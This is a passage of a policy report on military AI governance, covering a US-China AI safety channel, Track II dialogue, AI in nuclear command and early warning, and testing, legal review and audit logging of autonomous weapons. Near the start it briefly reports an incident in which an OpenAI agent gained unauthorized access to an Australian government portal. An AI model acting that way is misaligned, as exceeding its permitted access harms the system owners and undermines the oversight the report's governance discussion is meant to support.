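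A malfunctioning weapon may not count as an AI incident. Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving each side's models. In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but his examples were about testing models and keeping human judgement in command. The incidents that had alarmed the public before the summit were also civilian, such as one in June in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal. If a navy's autonomous boat fired on a foreign ship, the AI channel might connect the navy to civilian specialists in language models who had no authority over a fleet and no way to reach anyone who did.

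The memorandum between the armed forces may therefore matter more for autonomous weapons, though it received less attention. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communication. A military crisis line would probably reach officers who command weapons, but the Chinese announcement does not mention AI or uncrewed craft. The two militaries could name uncrewed craft in the memorandum, or the staff of the AI channel could have standing instructions to pass any incident involving a weapon to the military line at once.

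### The unofficial dialogue

Experts outside government have discussed these problems longer than officials have. Since 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have run a dialogue on AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, led the two sides at the start. Diplomats call such meetings "Track II" because the participants do not represent their governments, though they often have access to them. Zhou Bo, the Chinese officer who called for confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020, later became a senior fellow at the Tsinghua centre.

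Fu and Allen described the early discussions in a joint article in December 2020. The experts had considered which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how humans should supervise such weapons, and what international norms the two countries might support. The two institutions have since worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. The glossary matters because a message about an "autonomous" boat or a "loss of control" is of little use if the translator and the officer who reads it understand those terms differently.

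In such a dialogue, people can explore a concession without committing their government to it. A Chinese expert can ask what Americans would count as a reportable malfunction without either side having to admit that it has had one. But no participant can order a military to answer a call on a crisis line. The official talks later took up human control and communication about incidents, which the experts had wanted governments to discuss. Officials had their own reasons to raise both subjects, so this is only weak evidence that the dialogue influenced them.

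### Whether an undefined channel is worth having

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking. CBS News reported that analysts valued the September summit, which produced no breakthroughs, because it set up working groups that could help keep disputes from escalating. The history of the Moscow link supports this view. It began with an equally vague promise, and the governments took eight years to define the accidents they would report and 24 to agree on the notification centres. Johnson had a direct line in 1967 because the governments had not waited for complete definitions.

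The United States and China have had direct links since 1998, but adding more lines has not made China much more willing to answer during a crisis. By contrast, operators tested the Moscow link every hour, and the leaders who set it up had just been through the Cuban missile crisis. An AI channel with Beijing could also go unanswered in a crisis if staff do not exchange messages on it beforehand.

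Vague commitments can also do harm, although Liu calls the ambiguity of the May summit "mutually useful" and it probably did help both leaders claim success. An autonomous American boat might attack by mistake after Trump and Xi had promised that humans would take part in every military decision. A Chinese officer who believed the promise would conclude that a human had approved the attack, and would find the true explanation harder to accept. An unanswered call carries a similar risk, because the caller may mistake a delay in Beijing's bureaucracy for a decision to fight.

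The governments could easily reduce both dangers, so neither is a good reason to give up the channel. They could name the duty offices, exchange test messages every day, list the incidents that require a call and agree on the wording of a first message. The promise on human involvement could state that machines may still malfunction. None of this would reveal how a weapon works, and outsiders could tell from the test messages alone whether China regards the channel as more than a sign of good relations. Until then, commanders should assume that nobody will answer and set their weapons to stop without needing a call.

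## Nuclear weapons and strategic stability

Strategic stability between nuclear powers depends mostly on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. A government that expects enough of its weapons to survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, while one that expects to lose them has to decide whether to retaliate before the warheads arrive. A missile from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take less than 15.

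In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement and later worked at the Pentagon, considers it too early to measure AI's effect on strategic stability. In *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) already calls the integration of AI into nuclear-related systems "rapid". Outsiders can hardly settle the disagreement because governments keep these systems secret.

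### Early warning

On 26 September 1983, sunlight on clouds caused the Soviet satellite warning system to show, falsely, that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that he had judged the alarm false because nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

Modern image recognition might have identified the reflections. But militaries have recordings of test launches and none of a nuclear attack, so they would have to train the software partly on simulations. An adversary might also feed it false data. And if the software had been right for years, an officer in Petrov's position would find it harder to overrule, or the military might have abolished that post.

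A calculation with invented numbers shows why his judgement mattered. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 night in 10,000. If *p* is the chance of a real attack that night, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

On a quiet night, if the prior probability of an attack is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises that to 9%. In a severe crisis, if the prior probability is one in a thousand, an alarm from the original system is 91% likely to be real. Officers would be right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, although about one in eleven would still be false. Someone has to estimate the prior probability from the political situation, because launch data contain no information about it.

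AI could also make early warning safer, for instance by comparing satellite and radar data within seconds to expose a false alarm. Horowitz adds that trusting AI too little is also risky, because officers who ignore a reliable system may miss its evidence that an alarm is false.

### Decision aids for leaders

After an alarm, officers summarize the evidence and present the leader with options. A decision-support system could do this faster and estimate how many weapons would survive if the leader waited. If it showed that the country's missile submarines were safe, the leader would have a good reason not to launch based on an alarm alone.

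The same system could also rank the possible strikes. People under time pressure tend to rely on quick intuition, which makes the top-ranked option hard to resist. That recommendation may also be arbitrary, as the inconsistent answers in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues suggest.

Speakers at a New York forum warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). Faster analysis gives a leader extra minutes only if the rival's forces do not also speed up and the leader's own staff do not use the time saved to set an earlier deadline.

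### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by hiding missiles in submarines or driving them around on trucks. Drones could watch the trucks continuously while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines passing through.

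An attacker that has found a truck-mounted launcher still has to hit it, and a truck that travels at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position after a missile's 30-minute flight. The attacker also has to hit nearly all the launchers. If a country has 100 launchers and each has an independent 90% chance of being destroyed, about ten would survive on average, and the chance that none would is roughly 1 in 38,000. At 99%, one would survive on average, and the chance that none would rises to 37%. In practice, these chances would not be independent, because a single hacked network could reveal the position of every truck.

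Submarines are even harder to track. Underwater drones have little power, and radio signals barely travel through seawater, so a drone that found a submarine would struggle to follow it and report its position. Horowitz thinks that ending submarines' ability to hide would take advances in batteries and miniaturized electronics as well as AI.

But the owner of the missiles does not know the attacker's chances of success and may assume the worst. It might send its launchers out of their garages early in a crisis, which the rival could take for preparations to attack. Good surveillance can reassure a government that gets an alarm at such a moment, because seeing its rival's launchers still parked is some evidence that the alarm is false.

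### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian radar station used to detect incoming nuclear missiles. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from trucks inside Russia, and hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said some of the drones carried on under AI guidance after losing their link.

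Russia did not use nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on part of its nuclear force, although its published doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for doing so. This suggests that such an attack need not lead to nuclear war. It is weaker evidence about an attack on a country with fewer nuclear weapons, because most of Russia's submarines and land-based missiles were never in danger.

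Command systems may be a bigger problem, since some states use the same radars, satellites and communications for conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker might destroy a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, and the defender might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. A weapon such as the Harpy could attack that radar without an operator having chosen it. States could agree to program such weapons to avoid early-warning stations, though each would first have to say which sites it wanted protected.

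Leaders may also fear that autonomous weapons will defeat their forces before they have time to think. They could then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land, or give local commanders advance authority to launch. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already account for sudden conventional defeat. If autonomous weapons were cheap enough to help a weaker state stop an invasion, they could even make that state less dependent on nuclear threats.

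### Why insecure states may automate more

Horowitz mainly argues that states will take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike capability. A country with well-hidden submarines gains little from an automatic response and would risk an accident, but a country that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may want a machine that ensures retaliation anyway. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats have a further motive, because automation removes the risk that subordinates will disobey an order to launch.

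The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter, during the Cold War. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully operational. In most accounts, it would try to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so it probably feared losing its leaders and communications more than losing its weapons. A North Korean law of September 2022 reflects a similar fear. It requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, but does not specify whether people or machines would carry this out.

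Perimeter could also have had a calming effect, because Soviet leaders who knew that retaliation would follow their deaths had less reason to launch on a doubtful alarm. The danger was that the system might wrongly detect an attack when the General Staff could not answer.

The Future of Life Institute (2023), an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI can destabilize deterrence and make nuclear use more likely, both through its use in command systems and by making existing arsenals less effective as deterrents. The second point is a serious problem for Horowitz's argument, because he expects secure states to be cautious, and better tracking of their nuclear weapons could make them insecure.

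Horowitz accepts that the risk from tracking submarines would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He illustrates the uncertainty of forecasts with a 2017 survey in which researchers on average expected AI to need about 45 years to do mathematical research. AI was doing such research by 2026. This gives the pessimists' argument more weight, though progress in mathematics does not remove physical limits such as the short range of radio in seawater. Horowitz's reply that militaries want weapons they can control is strongest for launch decisions. It is weaker for tracking, because a navy that follows its rival's submarines keeps full control of its own forces while making the rival less secure.

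### What governments have promised

| Date | Who made the commitment or demand | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | The presidents of the United States and China | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions | Nuclear command, control and communications systems |
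| December 2026 | The 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons | The weapons of all nuclear-armed states |

None of these texts is legally binding on the nuclear powers. The 2022 commitment goes further than the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima on 16 November 2024, because it covers actions that *inform* a decision, which would include early warning and advice. The United States used similar words in its nuclear policy of October 2022, promising a "human in the loop". Horowitz names four countries that have made such statements. They do not include Russia, North Korea or Pakistan, which he thinks are the most tempted to automate.

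Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. In it, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole command system and urged nuclear powers to publish policies on how they would ensure this. However, every nuclear-weapon state voted against the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026).

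Governments that had promised human control would not vote for a UN resolution demanding it. The United States objected in general to international control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The wording may also have mattered, because a demand for human control over the entire command system could apply to automated communications and warning systems, which a leader can use while still making the final decision.

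States had another opportunity in spring 2026, at the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members include the five recognized nuclear powers. Early drafts of the conference's final document contained language on AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reported that negotiators dropped it, although only Russia opposed it. The language would have been lost even if Russia had accepted it, because the conference failed to agree on any final document. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, this was largely because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran.

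The parties to the separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons made the most recent appeal on 4 December 2026. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted their meeting, according to WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### What human control leaves open

A promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control rules out letting a machine start a nuclear war by itself, but it sets no minimum for the time or information the human must have.

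Suppose a missile will land in 12 minutes and the leader must decide by minute nine for the order to go out in time. Without AI, officers spend seven minutes checking the alarm and briefing the leader, who then has two minutes to decide. With AI, a screen shows the leader an assessment and a recommended strike at minute two. The leader could use the remaining seven minutes to ask for a second radar check, or could approve the strike at once. All three cases satisfy the 2024 statement.

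A leader might also switch on an automatic system during a crisis, set to launch if it detected nuclear explosions, and argue that switching it on was the human decision. The statement does not clearly rule this out, or specify whether the human must be the head of state. SIPRI (2026) compared how China, India and the United States might apply terms such as "human control" and "human judgement", and found little official clarity.

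Other governments cannot check the promise directly. An inspector might see a console with a key that an officer has to turn, but could not rule out another way to launch through the software, or an update installed after the visit. Nuclear powers also have good reason to keep rivals away from their command systems, since knowing how a system works makes it easier to attack. Even complete access would not show whether an officer was judging the evidence or just agreeing with the machine.

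Counting weapons is easier, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. A working paper for the NPT Review Conference (2026) noted that this left nuclear powers with no binding, verifiable limits on their arsenals.

More specific promises would leave less room for evasion. Governments could require two independent types of sensor to confirm an attack, forbid software from recommending a launch, and regularly test officers with false alarms. Horowitz suggests the easiest step may be to share safety technology that does not improve anyone's weapons, similar to the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. He admits it is unclear how this would work technically.

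### Nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft

In 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a large nuclear warhead. In October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested one under nuclear power. Horowitz writes that such a vehicle could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Its makers would have to choose between giving it a communications link that an enemy might jam and letting it act without one. It would also have no crew to notice if something went wrong.

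*Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists autonomous nuclear-weapon systems as one of the two most likely nuclear uses of AI. These systems are attractive for their endurance. A country with few submarines might feel safer, and so be less inclined to fire early, if it had an uncrewed one that could stay hidden for months.

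The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed a ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed craft, but no nuclear power has signed it. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone. The United States would give up little, since it chose to put a crew aboard the B-21 bomber, and the general in charge of its nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop".

The drafters would also need a careful definition, because every nuclear missile is uncrewed once launched. They could ban nuclear weapons on any uncrewed craft that patrols or waits before it receives an order to attack. Such a ban would allow ordinary missiles and cover a Poseidon waiting off a coast, but Russia could argue that a Poseidon fired directly from a submarine is just a slow torpedo.

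### Whether the promise is worth having

Sceptics can fairly say that governments have promised only what they already intended to do, because leaders do not want a machine to start a nuclear war in their name. The states most likely to automate have also promised the least.

The same self-interest makes the promise more believable than most commitments that nobody can inspect. A government that secretly broke it would risk its own destruction through a software error. It would also lose part of the benefit of an automatic response, which deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret anyway, so that loss would not stop a government that cared more about assured revenge, or about having a reason to wait before launching, than about deterrence.

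The promise can also affect decisions inside a government. An officer who objects to a proposed automatic launch system can cite the president's statement, and legislators can refuse to fund the system. In December 2024 the US Congress wrote into law a policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Congress can question officials and see classified budgets, so it can check compliance in ways that a foreign government cannot.

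## Testing, legal review and auditing of military AI

States carry out most checks on military AI themselves, and other governments rarely see the results. An agreement could set a minimum for these checks and require an audit, in which people who neither built nor operate a system examine it, its records and its testing. How much this would reassure anyone depends on what a clean test record can prove.

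### The checks in order

Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed patrol boat that can recognize and attack armed vessels. Its staff first specify what the boat must do, in which waters, and how often it may be wrong. If they ask only for "high accuracy", nobody can later show that the boat has failed. A usable requirement might be that, among fishing vessels, the boat wrongly attacks in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, both by day and at night.

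| Check | Who usually does it | What an independent auditor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Staff of the service that will use the boat | Confirms that a test could show the boat failing them |
| Data | Supplier | Looks for missing vessel types and weather, and for recordings used in both training and testing |
| Simulation | Supplier and military engineers | Writes scenarios that the supplier has not seen |
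| Field tests | Military test unit | Chooses some of the conditions and plays the enemy |
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Confirms that the lawyers saw the failures as well as the successes |
| Approval | Senior officials | Reports to them directly, not through the programme's managers |
| Monitoring in use | Operating unit | Compares errors in service with errors in testing |
| Review after a software change | Programme office, testers and lawyers | Checks who decided that a change was too small to review |

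Lawyers should begin their review early and return to it when test results are available. They can judge a rifle largely from its design, but they need an autonomous boat's error rates to decide whether it can distinguish a warship from a trawler. They may conclude that the boat is lawful only far from shipping lanes, and testers then have to check that it stays there.

### Article 36

The main legal basis for these reviews is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A party that imports a drone therefore has to review it even if the seller has already done so.

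The protocol has 174 parties, including China, Russia, Britain and France. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not joined, so Article 36 does not bind them. The United States has nevertheless reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I lets each state decide how to review new weapons. It does not require field tests, an independent reviewer or publication, and governments rarely publish their reviews. Ukraine's delegate told experts in Geneva that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties to it have none, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026.

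### The Geneva clauses on review and testing

Article 36 was written for weapons that change little after purchase. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS added a second duty, to review any modification with a "significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word could make the clause too permissive. Britain preferred "material", which it called the more familiar standard in legal reviews. Under any of these wordings, someone has to judge how much an update changes, and the supplier will usually know most about that.

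On 3 September the United States said it could not accept the clause on modifications. Russia wanted to delete a subparagraph, apparently the same one, as redundant. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil recalled an earlier American suggestion that might have saved the clause. It referred to substantial changes in the circumstances where the weapon could lawfully be used. That wording might not cover an update that made errors more frequent but left the approved uses unchanged.

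Türkiye objected to language taken from a protocol it had not joined. The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, it put on record that each state would conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 "in accordance with its own obligations". The duty to review therefore apparently stayed in the text the group adopted that evening, but states outside the protocol can argue that it adds nothing to their existing obligations. The transcript does not show whether the clause on modifications also stayed in.

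The testing clause also lost detail. The July draft called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", which the ICRC considered essential. Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted the text to mention realistic simulations, while Britain wanted to require simulations only when necessary. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability is impossible to guarantee in a learning system, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

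Nottingham University proposed defining reliability as the probability that a weapon functions correctly. Testers could have measured that, but the group cut reliability along with other standards. When the chair presented the report a week later, he said its risk-mitigation measures were based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. He did not mention an error rate or an outside examiner, and a government could claim to understand a weapon after very few trials.

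### What a clean test record supports

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and the boat never attacks wrongly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 1 in 1,000. A boat with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test series. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials alone cannot show that.

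A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need roughly 4,700 trials to support the same claim. If they fix the fault, they can't discard the failure and still count the earlier successes, because those came from tests of the old software.

An earlier illustration assumed an error rate of 1 in 10,000. Supporting that figure would take 30,000 trials without an error, or more than four years of testing at 20 trials a day. A navy that stopped after 3,000 could not rule out ten wrongful attacks in a year when its fleet had 10,000 encounters.

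Trials run under similar conditions provide less evidence than independent ones. If the testers run 100 trials on each of 30 days, with the same weather and target vessels throughout each day, the boat may succeed in all of a day's trials or fail in all of them. In the worst case, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

Testers can easily run a million trials in simulation, but the results apply to the simulator rather than the boat. Suppose they repeat 200 simulated encounters at sea and the boat behaves as predicted every time. By the same formula, its real behaviour could still differ from the simulation in up to 1.5% of encounters, 15 times the failure rate they want to establish. More simulated trials would not reduce that figure. Simulation is much better for finding failures, because engineers can vary the light, the waves and the enemy's tactics until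 the software makes a mistake, then check whether the boat makes the same mistake at sea.

### Why the bound lapses

The bound holds only for encounters like those in the tests. Suppose that 3 of the 3,000 test encounters involve militia fishing vessels in close formation, and that the boat wrongly attacks such vessels 10% of the time and makes no other errors. It then has about a 73% chance of completing the tests without an error. If a rival later sends out enough of these vessels to make up half of all encounters, the boat will wrongly attack in 1 encounter in 20, although its clean test record supported a bound of 1 in 1,000.

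An enemy makes this worse by looking for situations in which the software fails and recreating them. New surroundings can also make it worse. A boat tested among steel trawlers in the Baltic may meet wooden dhows in the Gulf, which look different on camera and reflect radar poorly.

Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after a software change, because the earlier trials tested a different system. A supplier that updated the boat every month would need 36,000 clean trials a year to keep supporting the 1 in 1,000 figure. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, records concern about continuously updated AI. Engineers can save some effort by replaying old recordings through the new version. This will reveal old errors that have come back, but it gives little new evidence if the developers used the same recordings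 to improve the software.

Monitoring can show that the bound no longer holds. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more errors in the first 500 encounters would be only about 1.4%. A navy could decide beforehand to withdraw the boats if that many errors occurred. It should also count wrong attacks that supervisors cancelled, because otherwise careful supervision will keep the error count low even as the software gets worse.

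### The American directive

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. After a software change, testers must check again that the weapon works safely.

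Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the undersecretary for research before development and the undersecretary for acquisition before fielding. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive this senior review but not the legal review. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as the Phalanx gun, do not need the senior review.

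Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions and a working group to help programmes through them. The revision does not prohibit any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled it, told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it "lays out requirements".

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have come out. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

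Outside experts disagreed about what to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions, whereas CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. The CSIS proposal would do more for testing, because officials can now put a missile through the full process without including the software that picks its targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also points to a lack of specific testing protocols for AI.

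Congress may set some rules itself. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. A panel's text can change before it becomes law.

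### The British rules

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers every kind of AI, from targeting aids to office software, throughout each system's life. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess ethical risks as well as safety, and refer the most serious cases to more senior officials.

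Military lawyers conduct the legal reviews that Article 36 requires of Britain. Since 2022 the British government has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The American directive does not rule out such weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The British rules would cover more systems. A targeting aid like Maven clearly falls under JSP 936, but it is doubtful that the American directive covers it unless it forms part of a weapon. The American process is easier to audit because an outsider with access could check whether three named office-holders had signed before a weapon entered service. It would be harder to establish whether a British team had rated an ethical risk too low. JSP 936 appears to remain in force in late 2026.

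### Fewer testers and tighter deadlines

Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office's director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 46 and said a review had found redundant work. It is unclear whether the office has regained any of those posts. The office mainly oversees tests that the services run, so the cut left about half as many independent staff to question the results but did not halve the testing itself.

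Britain does not publish a comparable figure for the people who check military AI. The government announced in 2025 that it would cut the ministry's civil service costs by at least 10% by 2030, which may affect the people who do this work.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to buy these weapons faster. It wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). By the end of December, the project's leaders are due to talk to Congress about giving the command powers to acquire weapons. If it gets them, the people under pressure to field autonomous weapons quickly could also manage their development. Guidance from November is meant to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

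Some of this haste is reasonable, because soldiers under drone attack need defences now and a slow review can also lead to deaths. Officials could approve such a weapon for a narrow use after a few hundred trials, then allow wider use as evidence accumulates. That requires more testers in the months after fielding, but the Pentagon's independent testing office now has fewer.

### What a log must hold

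Auditors need to reconstruct individual engagements as well as count errors. Nottingham University proposed to the Geneva experts defining traceability as "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors". The invented log below shows what this could involve when a supervisor approves each shot.

| Time | Entry | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07.1 | Radar data and the exact camera images that the software processed | Whether a person could have recognized a fishing vessel |
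| 02:14:07.9 | Software version 4.2, with peacetime settings | Whether this was the version that the testers had approved |
| 02:14:08.3 | Classification as an armed vessel, 91% confidence; recommendation to fire | What the software got wrong |
| 02:14:08.6 | Recommendation and one still image appear on the supervisor's screen | What the supervisor knew |
| 02:14:11.8 | Supervisor approves | How long the supervisor had to think |
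| 02:14:12.4 | Boat fires; communications link working | Whether anyone could still have cancelled |

The supervisor approved after 3.2 seconds, based on a single picture. Without the log's fourth and fifth entries, the navy could truthfully report that a human had made the decision, and nobody could tell how little that person had seen. If the boat fires without approval, the log should instead record the order that activated it, including the limits on area, time and targets.

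Small technical faults can ruin such a record. If the supervisor's clock runs four seconds slow, the approval will seem to come before the recommendation. Video compressed after the event may differ enough from the original images that the software classifies the vessel differently in a replay. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues showed that auditors can't rely on a language model to repeat its advice, so the log has to contain its original answer.

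Storage is a minor problem on a boat. A camera recording at ten megabits per second produces about 3.2 terabytes in a 30-day patrol, which fits on one commercial drive. A loitering munition has to transmit the essential log entries before it strikes, and jamming may prevent that.

The log should also record recommendations that supervisors reject. If supervisors approve 500 recommendations out of 500, either the software is excellent or they have stopped checking. Auditors can find out which by planting false recommendations during exercises. If supervisors reject only 40 of 100 planted errors, their review stops fewer than half of the software's mistakes.

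### Secrets and independence

Auditors of a weapon need classified information, such as how it recognizes targets and what causes it to make mistakes. Governments already give some outsiders this kind of access. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has staff with security clearances and can publish a summary without revealing the details. A public summary could give the number of trials, the range of conditions and whether the weapon met its requirement. Even a summary may help an enemy, for example by revealing that the weapon was not tested in fog.

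Suppliers also have commercial secrets, but an auditor can measure the software's failure rate without seeing its code, by running it on recordings the supplier has never had. To find out why the software fails, the auditor will usually need records of the training data and earlier test results, and a supplier has little reason to hand these over after it has been paid.

The buyer therefore has to secure access in the contract. Procurement is the stage at which states set requirements for human control and carry out legal reviews and assurance, as UNODA (2026) notes in announcing a SIPRI report on the subject. Useful terms would include:

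- a working copy of every software version for the auditors, with records of its training data and all test results, including failures;
- notice of each update, and no installation until government testers agree;
- government ownership of the logs, in a format that others can read;
- the right to suspend the system, and a duty on the supplier to help find the fault.

Under the June US memorandum, companies need prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This should help keep the tested version in service. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would also have to wait for permission to correct it, so the government needs someone who can approve urgent repairs at any hour.

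Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. Crowell & Moring read this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier may then hesitate to disclose tests suggesting that its model is unfit for some military task. An auditor with direct access to those tests would not have to rely on the supplier to disclose them.

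Auditors can lose their independence without breaking any rule. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The company QinetiQ runs many of Britain's military test ranges and also sells uncrewed systems, so someone else should examine any tests of its products. An auditor's budget and career should not depend on the supplier or the office that wants the weapon.

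Independent auditors are of little use if nobody has to respond to their findings, as the Patriot missile system's long-known identification problems showed. Officials who approve a weapon despite an auditor's objection should at least have to sign a written explanation that legislators could later read.

### Accepting another state's audit

Many countries buy the same weapons, and few can afford thousands of trials. Allies already rely on some of each other's checks. NATO members can ask the government of a supplier's country to inspect the quality of the work there. About 30 states accept each other's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement. But in 2014 its members lowered the highest level of assurance at which they generally had to recognize a foreign certificate. Governments that are this cautious about computer products will probably want to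 repeat the most important tests of a weapon.

States could still share much of their testing. A buyer that receives the raw results of 3,000 trials can check which conditions they covered and test only the missing ones, such as its own coastline and fishing fleet. It should not just adopt the seller's conclusion, since the failure rate may differ in its waters. Its lawyers also need to do their own review, because the buyer may have joined treaties that the seller has not.

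Rivals are unlikely to accept each other's audits. China could not tell whether an American auditor had tested the version used on the boats, and would have to trust that the logs were genuine. The two governments could more easily agree on how many trials to run, what counts as a failure, and which changes require new tests. Britain told the Geneva experts that a voluntary exchange of legal review practices could build confidence in the standards that states apply. A government that has described its tests in detail will find it harder to explain later why it skipped them, although such an exchange would not prove to a rival that its weapons are safe.

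## Verifying that states comply

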